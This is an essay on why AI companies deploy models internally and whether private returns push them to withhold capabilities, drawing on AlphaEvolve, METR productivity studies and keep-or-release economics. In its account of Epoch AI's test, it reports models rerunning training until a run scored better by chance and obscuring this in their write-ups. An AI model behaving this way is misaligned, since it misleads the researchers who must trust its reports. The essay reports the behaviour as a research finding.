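# Private returns from internally deployed AI and the incentive to keep capabilities undisclosed

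## Internal deployment, capability disclosure and the argument that links them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) usually use a new model in-house before anyone else can, a practice researchers call internal deployment. They use it for work such as writing software, preparing training data and designing experiments for the next model. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. For most of that time, people outside the company knew little about what the model could do.

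A company that uses its own AI keeps the resulting gain, called its private return, and may keep it for longer if rivals do not know about it. Several researchers have therefore concluded that AI companies will increasingly hold back their best systems and information about them. Whether the researchers are right depends on a few separate claims and on what "deploying" and "disclosing" a model mean.

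### From training to release

A developer first trains a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. During training, engineers save checkpoints, snapshots of the weights that they can run and examine. They test some of these, use one or more inside the company, and may eventually sell access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups the company's precautions by roughly these stages: sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests (which check whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale once outsiders have access.

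The model a company uses internally may differ from the one it eventually releases to customers. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that developers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, in their own research, and that an internal model may be able to read the company's code or launch training runs. Companies may never release some models. One researcher whom Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to keep their large base models to themselves and sell cheaper distilled ones, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger model's outputs.

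There is no sharp line between testing a model and using it. An engineer who gives a new model a real bug in the company's code learns whether the model can fix it and, if it can, ends up with working code. Kwon and Casper argue that automating research with a model is operational use because it produces value, and may also be part of development because it generates data for improving the model. A company can also come to depend on a model without a single decision to deploy it, as staff connect it to more tools, train it further on internal code and split off variants for particular jobs. The six months before GPT-4's release may have been both testing and use. Stix and colleagues count them as internal deployment, while Field, Douglas and Krueger recount that OpenAI reported spending them on safety research, risk assessment and iteration.

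Internal use can begin very soon after training. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise and dismisses it as far too small, but it would have no effect unless such use might otherwise start within those 14 days. Outside testers have tended to get access much later. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), external evaluations until recently often covered only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release.

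Any rule on the start of internal use therefore has to define when that use begins. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a hash of a checkpoint (a short fingerprint of its exact weights) with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using that checkpoint for anything beyond safety testing. Continuing to train the same weights would not count as use. annawang concedes that the waiting period could just as well start from the first checkpoint, the final one, or any that sufficiently resembles the one eventually deployed.

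### Two definitions of internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same wording but add that the system must be functioning and generating value, which distinguishes it from a tool still under construction.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the exclusivity condition. They count a model as internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks" inside the developer, whether or not customers can also use it. These tasks materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure, and include AI research and engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure.

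OpenAI's coding model Codex illustrates how the two definitions differ. OpenAI has disclosed that its research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for a Codex release. While a version of Codex is unreleased, this work counts as internal deployment under both definitions. Once OpenAI releases that version, the work still counts under the privileged-task definition but not under the exclusive-use definition, although the same engineers may go on using the model for the same job, with the same opportunities for undetected error. If OpenAI instead used an unreleased version only to draft advertising copy, that would count under the exclusive-use definition but not the privileged-task one. Such cases are probably rare, since Charnock and colleagues expect that companies will very likely give privileged work to any model they keep to themselves.

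Internal deployment here means the use of an AI system for real work, whether ordinary business tasks or privileged ones, inside the company that developed it, even if outsiders can use the system too. This broader definition is more useful for the question of private returns because a company can profit from using a model that it also sells. Charnock and colleagues suggest the term "unreleased model" for a model that only its developer can use. Much of the worry about secrecy concerns unreleased models, but a company can also keep quiet about how it uses a public one.

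### What a company can withhold, and from whom

Releasing a model means giving outsiders access to it, while disclosing a capability means telling someone outside the company about it. A company can do either without the other. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes how, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model capable of gold-medal-level performance in the most prestigious mathematics competition and would not release it for months. The public knew about that model but could not use it.

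A company might withhold four things about an AI system: that it exists, what it can do, what the company uses it for, and how it works. Each is useful to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues note that early knowledge of a new training run is sensitive business information, and that describing how a company uses its models could reveal its workflows or suggest new applications to others. Details of how a system works, such as its training methods, may let a rival reproduce it. A company can, to some degree, disclose some of these things without the others. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. Such an announcement reveals that the model exists and some of what it can do, but a competitor still has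 to work out how to build one.

The effects of disclosure also depend on who receives the information. Rivals can use it to copy a capability or speed up their own work, and Charnock and colleagues worry that news of one company shifting much of its computing power to internal use could push others to follow. Investors use it to value the company and decide whether to finance its next model. Regulators need it to tell whether their rules apply and whether to step in. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot get it on their own, because internal systems produce none of the user reports, outside research or press coverage that released products do. The public includes customers, journalists and independent researchers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that all of these people know little about internally deployed systems, but accepts that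 some limits on disclosure are necessary to protect trade secrets.

Disclosing a capability publicly also reveals it to rivals. A confidential report to a regulator need not, though Kwon and Casper acknowledge that companies have reason to fear leaks, security breaches and transparency laws that could force an agency to publish what it holds. Charnock and colleagues describe one case of selective disclosure, a 2026 exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to their most capable internal models.

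Concealment is a company's decision not to disclose a capability it knows about. A company may also say nothing without concealing anything, because nobody has asked or because its staff have not yet measured what a model can do. Concealment is also different from making a false statement, such as telling a regulator that a model cannot do something when it can. An outsider who sees only that a company has published nothing cannot tell whether the omission was an oversight or a decision.

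### The argument from private gain to concealment

Stix and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument that private returns lead to secrecy. They observe that AI researchers provide the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company. A company that could automate this work might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and it could gain far more from using its models than from selling access to them. If the first company to reach human-level general AI takes most of the market, it would make sense for a company to deny competitors the use of its best systems and to stop sharing information about them. Kwon and Casper reach a similar conclusion in fewer steps, arguing that companies that replace rare and expensive talent with AI gain a competitive advantage and will arrange their activities to preserve it.

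Set out step by step, the argument has four premises:

1. Internal use of advanced AI yields large gains.
2. Those gains are worth more to a company while its rivals lack them.
3. Releasing the system, or even letting news of the capability out, shortens the time for which rivals lack them.
4. What secrecy preserves is worth more than what release or an announcement would earn.

So the company conceals the capability.

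A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that being the only company with a capability is worth an extra *e* dollars a month, and that this exclusivity lasts *T* months under secrecy but only *T′* months after disclosure. Secrecy then preserves roughly *e* × (*T* − *T′*). If disclosure would bring in *r* dollars, from sales for instance, the company does better by staying silent only when

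*e* × (*T* − *T′*) > *r*.

If exclusivity is worth $100 million a month and disclosure would cut it from eight months to five, secrecy preserves $300 million. A company that could earn $500 million by releasing the model should release it. The inequality counts only the part of the gain from internal use that depends on rivals not having the capability, because a company that releases a model can keep using it. A model could therefore save its developer a great deal of money and still provide no reason for secrecy.

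The claim that internal use yields large gains would be weaker if gains on individual tasks did little to improve the company's results. Engineers may write code several times faster without finishing the next model any sooner, perhaps because computing power still limits their experiments. The claim would also be weaker if a company could buy similar help from a competitor, since the return on using its own model is only what that model adds over the best available alternative.

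A large gain may be worth no more to a company when its rivals lack it. A company that uses AI to cut its electricity consumption saves just as much electricity if its rivals do so too, although competition might eventually pass some of the saving on to customers. Faster research is different if each improvement helps produce the next, because a small lead can then grow. Evidence that leads do not grow, or that rivals usually reach the same capability independently within weeks, would count against the second premise. The phrase "winner takes all", which Stix and colleagues take from the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, does not settle whether that premise holds. In the report, the phrase rests on the economics of selling AI. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, while answering a query costs a few cents, so the leader can serve many users cheaply. This is a reason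 to sell widely, and it supports release at least as well as it supports secrecy.

A company that releases a model lets rivals use it for their own research and, through distillation, train models on its answers. If the company only announces a capability, rivals learn just that something is possible, and perhaps that they should hurry. The company loses little by disclosing a capability if rivals would catch up just as fast without the announcement, or if the secret would get out anyway. The researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed mentioned insiders leaking milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities among the pressures against secrecy.

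The last premise fails wherever a company would gain more from release or publicity than it would protect through secrecy. Training a frontier model is expensive, and companies pay for the next one partly with revenue from customers and money from investors, both of whom want to know what they are buying. Withholding a model can also let a competitor take the market. Stix and colleagues cite press reporting in which an Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A company can also sell a weaker version of a model and keep the full one for itself. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field, Douglas and Krueger a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and researchers' expectations are weaker evidence than what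 companies have done.

Even if all four premises hold, they give a company a motive to hide information from rivals, and from the public because rivals can see what is made public. Explaining why it would withhold the same information from a regulator bound to confidentiality requires a further premise, either that the regulator will leak it or that the regulator will intervene. Avoiding intervention is a different kind of motive. Charnock and colleagues note that admitting to highly autonomous internal models, or to weak human oversight of them, could invite scrutiny. The law also limits a company's choice, since California and New York have enacted requirements to report on some internal use.

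Companies also hold models back for other reasons. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI finished a system called Voice Engine in late 2022 but did not make it publicly available until early 2024, using the time to do safety research and design safeguards. They commend this caution. To outsiders, such a delay can look much the same as one meant to protect a lead.

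## What companies gain from AI they use themselves

The argument that private gain leads companies to conceal their AI's capabilities starts from the claim that they gain a great deal by using that AI themselves. Google has published some of the most detailed evidence for this claim. It uses its AlphaEvolve system to improve its data centres, chips and training code, and can measure many of the savings directly. Faster research could be worth far more to an AI company than cheaper computing, but it is harder to measure, and much of the evidence consists of employees' estimates of their own productivity.

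### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent, a system in which language models write and revise programs largely on their own. An engineer gives it a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts it may change. The engineer also writes an evaluation function, which is code that runs any candidate program and returns a score, such as its running time. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, the system then repeats four steps:

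1. It takes an earlier program from a database, adds a few others for inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt along with their scores.
2. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the program. In the 2025 version, a small, fast model supplied most of the ideas and a larger one supplied occasional better ones.
3. The system makes the changes and runs the evaluation function on the result. Weak candidates fail on small, cheap tests and never reach the expensive ones.
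4. The new program and its score go into the database. The best programs become starting points for later rounds, but the database also keeps some variety so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

Most of the models' suggestions can be useless without doing harm, because the evaluation function rejects the useless ones. Both the search and the models matter, since results got worse when Novikov and colleagues gave the models the same starting program every time and when they used only a small model. A company with better language models should therefore get more out of a system like this.

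AlphaEvolve only works on problems where a computer can score the answer, and people still have to pose the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that they spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. Any estimate of what a company gains from AlphaEvolve should subtract the cost of that labour.

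### Savings in data centres, chips and training

One of AlphaEvolve's first uses at Google was deciding which machine should run which job. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, but no new job can use them. AlphaEvolve searched for a formula to rank the available machines and arrived at

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

where *c* is the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job would take and *m* is the share of its free memory. A job that would take 20% of each scores −2.4. On a machine where it would take 20% of the free processing capacity but 80% of the free memory, it scores −5.25. The formula thus favours machines on which a job uses up both resources evenly.

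Google tested the formula in a simulator, on recent workloads not used in the search, and then applied it to all its data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement that accompanied their paper, says the formula had already been in use for more than a year.

Recovering 0.7% of the fleet's capacity is worth $70 million a year to Google for every $10 billion it spends annually to own and run the whole fleet. This assumes Google would otherwise have bought the same capacity at the fleet's average cost. The saving would be smaller if Google had no use for the extra capacity, and larger if it could not buy enough chips at any price. Google has published the formula, which suits its own mix of jobs and machines, and it keeps the saving even if competitors copy the formula.

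AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini itself. Much of that training is multiplying large grids of numbers, which is done by small specialised programs called kernels. A kernel divides each multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the grids. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the size, timing each candidate on Google's TPU chips. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the resulting rule than with the one experts had designed, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

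If a 23% speedup means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, the two percentages imply that the kernel took up roughly 5% of training time. Its running time would fall from a fraction *f* of the original training time to *f*/1.23, saving about 0.19*f*, which equals 1% when *f* is roughly 5%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 5%, because speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

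AlphaEvolve also saved the engineers time by reducing kernel tuning to days of automated experiments. The same work had taken them several months according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to Google DeepMind.

Two further results from 2025 show how much the benefit can vary. AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one another, by 32% in a configuration used to serve a model at scale. It also made the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and handles its outputs 15% faster. In a TPU circuit, AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits to remove, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that Google's standard chip-design software independently found the same inefficiency, so the discovery gave Google almost nothing it would not have had anyway.

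A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, the system had found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. It had also cut the extra writes to storage by Spanner, one of Google's databases, by 20%, and suggested ways to make software take up nearly 9% less storage. By then Google was also selling AlphaEvolve to other companies.

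Google chose which of these results to publish, and the list does not show how many attempts failed. Some of the percentages are also hard to convert into money. A 20% reduction in extra writes, for example, might save a lot or very little, depending on how much those writes cost. But Google runs several of these improvements in production and confirmed the scheduling gain after deployment. AlphaEvolve clearly saves Google money, and even a 1% saving is large at Google's scale.

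### What employees report

Savings on research labour could be much larger because, according to Stix and colleagues, AI researchers are a frontier company's scarcest and most valuable workers. Companies often point to how much of their code AI now writes. Dario Amodei wrote in 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI companies increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code as well.

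The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of what a company gains, because speeding up one part of a job saves at most the time that part took (Amdahl's law). Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest planning, reviewing and waiting for experiments. If AI wrote all of the code instantly, the same work would still take 70% of the week, making the engineer about 1.4 times as productive. Time spent checking the AI's code would reduce that gain, while using AI for planning and review as well would increase it.

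Some companies therefore ask their staff directly. Anthropic employees reported a mean fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's 2026 models. According to METR (2026), that figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people, while Anthropic's surveys for two earlier models had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR suspects that respondents to such surveys estimate how long their recent tasks would have taken without AI. This exaggerates the benefit, because people take on extra tasks once AI makes them quick. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but gain little because the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

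In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR tried to separate AI's effect on the speed of work from its effect on the work's value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier and expected the figure to reach 2.5 a year later.

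Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who like AI tools may have been more likely to reply. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine the public output of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew of an earlier METR experiment in which developers had badly misjudged how AI affected their work.

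### METR's productivity trials

In that experiment, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers chose tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had saved them time, and on average they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points. The AI tools they used are now long out of date, so their misjudgement matters more today than the slowdown, because it shows that sincere and experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

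METR (2026) has since reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI appeared to reduce completion times by 18% for developers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for newly recruited ones, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low a measure of the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made the hours they recorded for a single task unreliable.

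The follow-up therefore does not rule out a fourfold gain at Anthropic, whose staff use newer models and may do quite different work. Subtracting 40 points from the Slack poll's result would not correct it either. The trials show that the poll could be far off, and the follow-up suggests that such experiments become harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

### How well AI does research

Another approach is to test the models themselves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures "experimental research taste", meaning how well a model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test designs the experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries them out. Each run gets up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited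 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used their best attempt at each task as the baseline.

The result is expressed as a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

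For a company short of computing power, doubling the efficiency of its experiments would be very valuable. But the multiplier measures how quickly a model reaches a given result. The quality of the models' final results has risen much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The tasks also give unusually clear feedback, since the model can check its score after every experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts in the comparison could see their scores.

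Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas. Many combined or modified known methods, but none included a component new to the literature, and neither did the human experts' submissions. The tasks may reward careful combination of existing methods more than invention.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of invention, run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to develop a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced the technique.

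Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of the human technique's improvement, but Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after accounting for how much the method slowed training. The improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance, and their write-ups obscured this. In its notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Researchers at a company that used such an agent would need to check everything it reported, which would use up some of the time the agent saved.

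Newer models that had probably learned about the technique in training did better but still did not match the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. So carrying out a difficult idea was also an obstacle, even for models that knew it. The test covers only one technique, and another might have been easier or harder to find.

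Models also remain weaker at judging what is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

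These failures limit what AI can do alone, but a company could still gain a lot from AI if its researchers choose the problems, reject the bad ideas and leave most of the remaining work to AI.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

AI can speed up individual tasks much more than it raises a researcher's overall productivity, and it can raise researchers' productivity more than it speeds up the company's progress. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty kinds of task involved in developing frontier AI. If AI makes half of them ten times faster but does not speed up the rest, the slower half takes up nearly all the time. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and coding faster does not give them more chips.

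METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimates the overall effect at one company. Anthropic let METR interview staff and examine internal data, including training metrics and benchmark scores of unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding was that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research was probably responsible for most of the increase.

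Doubling the overall rate of progress would require a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026) estimates that increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve both because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find more efficient methods. If each accounts for half of normal progress and AI speeds up only the second, methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it.

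Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

research speed = √(labour × experimental compute).

With computing power held fixed, making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labour (2² to 3²). New methods also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so Cotra estimates a labour gain of roughly ten times. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from internal models.

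By the same formula, a large productivity gain reported in a survey might mean a much smaller gain in overall progress. If the fourfold gain reported with Mythos Preview were accurate, research would go twice as fast (√4 = 2). With methods accounting for half of progress, overall progress would be (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 times as fast. A twofold gain in the value of each person's work, the top of METR's survey range, would speed up overall progress by only about 20%.

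Cotra's figure of ten depends heavily on how much labour contributes to research speed. If labour contributed a third and experimental compute two thirds, the gain needed would be 8- to 27-fold, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The staff's twelvefold estimate is only weak evidence for Cotra's, because it is the kind of self-report that METR has found unreliable.

METR's twofold estimate has its own weaknesses. The public case for it rests mainly on comparing Anthropic's recent progress with its past progress, as measured by an index that combines many benchmark results. Nobody can observe how much progress Anthropic would have made over the same year without AI. METR believes AI explains most of the acceleration, but outsiders cannot check its reasons, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said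 it did so because the confidential details could help other developers speed up their own work.

Mowshowitz observes that the released models alone could suggest a steady pace with a single jump at Mythos, but that this reading is hard to defend once recent internal models are included. METR's estimate is better evidence than a staff poll because of the access METR had. A substantial acceleration at Anthropic now seems likely, though its size is uncertain and the same may not be true of other companies.

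### Gains that add up and gains that compound

Google's scheduling formula saves about 0.7% of the company's computing resources this year and, if nothing changes, will save about the same share next year. The amount saved grows only if the fleet does. Google can look for further savings, but each inefficiency it removes leaves less to save. For example, the kernel that took 5% of training time can yield another 1% only a few times.

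A gain compounds when it helps produce the next gain. Suppose a company takes six months to develop each new model. If a new tool makes development 20% faster after the first model, each later model takes five months. Now suppose instead that each new model speeds up development by another 20%. The development times shrink from 6 months to 5, 4.2, 3.5 and 2.9. Five models would take 30 months without any speedup, 26 months with the tool and about 21.5 months with the compounding gain.

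Rising research difficulty can offset compounding gains in speed. If each model needs 20% more research than the last because the easy improvements are gone, the extra speed only keeps the interval at six months. This is why Cotra argues that AI's help to researchers must keep growing just to hold progress at its new, faster rate. It is uncertain whether that help will grow fast enough to increase the rate further. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent more acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

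AlphaEvolve has a small feedback loop of this kind. It uses Gemini, has made Gemini faster to train, and works better with better models. But a 1% cut in training time shortens a 100-day run by only one day, which will barely speed up the next improvement to AlphaEvolve. Models that design experiments or write most of a company's research code could have a much stronger effect on their successors.

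A company's incentive to keep a model secret depends on how far it surpasses the best model that rivals can use. The TasteVal trends give a rough idea of how much such a lead might be worth. If the recent trend continues, a company with a three-month lead could get about twice as much out of each hour of experimental computing. But the trend in final results implies that, given the same 40 hours, the newer model would do only about 15% better. A three-month lead is therefore worth most to a company that already knows what result it wants and is short of the computing time to reach it.

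## When keeping a model in-house pays more than releasing it

An AI company's engineers can keep using a model while customers run other copies, so a large private return from internal use is not in itself a reason to withhold the model. Withholding pays only if release would hurt the company's business. The two most likely harms are less computing power for research, because some chips would have to serve customers instead, and imitation, because rivals can train their own models on a released model's answers.

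### How Google used AlphaEvolve and then sold it

Google's AlphaEvolve went from internal tool to commercial product in about two years. Google had already been using a scheduling formula from AlphaEvolve for more than a year when Novikov and colleagues described the system in May 2025. Google offered the system to selected customers that December (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and put it on general sale in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

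The computing power AlphaEvolve needed may partly explain why Google waited to offer it to customers. In May 2025, DeepMind's head of science, Pushmeet Kohli, told Scientific American that the system still needed too many resources for the company to offer it free on its own servers (*New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*). Protecting a lead seems a less likely reason, since Google published an account of how the system worked almost seven months before offering it to customers.

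Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines. Selling AlphaEvolve to customers like Klarna does not reduce Google's own savings. But if a rival AI developer used it to speed up training, Google could lose some of its lead and would have to weigh that loss against the revenue.

### The keep-or-release rule

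The earlier inequality valued exclusivity month by month. For a decision about release, it is simpler to value the lead as a whole. Let *R* be what a company would earn from releasing a model, after the ordinary costs of serving customers. Let *L* be the value of its lead if it keeps the model to itself, and *d* the fraction of that value that release would destroy. Withholding pays when

*d* × *L* > *R*.

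Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would earn 10 by releasing a model and that its lead is worth 30. It then makes more by withholding the model only if release would destroy more than a third of that lead. If release would destroy a fifth of the lead, the company would lose 6 and earn 10, so it should release the model. If release would destroy half, it would lose 15 to earn the same 10, so it should keep the model in-house.

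A shortage of chips makes withholding a model more attractive. If a company can't rent more chips, each chip it uses to serve customers is unavailable for research, and it loses whatever that research would have been worth (a loss denoted *C*). A company that can rent more only adds the rent to its cost of serving customers.

A need for money works the other way. A company that cannot raise enough from investors may value a dollar of sales at more than a dollar, because the sale lets it train a model it could not otherwise afford. Multiplying *R* by a factor *m* allows for this, and the rule becomes

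*d* × *L* > *m* × *R* − *C*.

The cases below are also invented. In all of them, release earns 10 and the lead is worth 30.

| The company's situation | Worth of the earnings (*m* × *R*) | Research displaced (*C*) | Withholding pays if release destroys more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of chips and money | 10 | 0 | 33% of the lead |
| Chips scarce | 10 | 4 | 20% |
| Chips very scarce | 10 | 10 | 0% |
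| Money scarce | 20 | 0 | 67% |
| Both scarce | 20 | 4 | 53% |

Competition changes the value of the lead. If a rival releases a comparable model and *L* falls from 30 to 6, a company with plenty of chips should release even if that eliminates its remaining lead. So it can make sense to withhold a model for a few months and then sell it. Withholding a model permanently makes sense only if the lead stays valuable, for instance because each internal model helps the company build the next one before rivals catch up.

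### Scarce chips

Anthropic's accounts suggest it needs both chips and money. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026). It still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Serving fewer customers would free chips for research but also cut the revenue that helps pay for chips.

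A shortage of chips is a weaker reason to withhold a company's best model than it first appears, because a chip serving an old model is just as unavailable for research as one serving a new model. If the company sells anything, it should sell whatever earns the most per chip, which may well be its newest model at a high price. Readers discussing Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview on the forum Hacker News quoted a price for selected partners of $25 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and $125 per million output tokens. One commenter said this was five times the price of Anthropic's Opus model.

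A company can also leave some of the computing to its customers. AlphaEvolve's customers run the evaluation function on machines of their choice, so Google has to supply only the computing for its language models. A shortage of chips justifies selling nothing only when using them for research is worth more to the company than any customer will pay.

### Imitation

To distil a competitor's model, a company has to send it a huge number of questions and collect the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

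Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026. They concluded that distillation had made development much faster and cheaper for the Chinese companies. They also reported that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

It is harder to tell how much of a lead distillation destroys. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the US think tank SCSP, compares the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores cannot show whether gains came from distillation or from Chinese engineers' own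 work. The gap also widened during 2025, when the security agencies say the campaigns were already under way, so distillation does not guarantee that followers will catch up.

Companies can also make their models harder to copy. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. The harm to Anthropic's lead may have fallen by less, because a distiller that can collect only a tenth as much data will presumably collect the most useful tenth. But if the defences keep working, they lower *d* and make release more attractive.

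These accusations all concern Chinese companies that were behind the American leaders. A leading developer may worry more about other leading developers, and there is no comparable evidence that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI distil one another's models. But they can still learn from a rival's release that an approach works.

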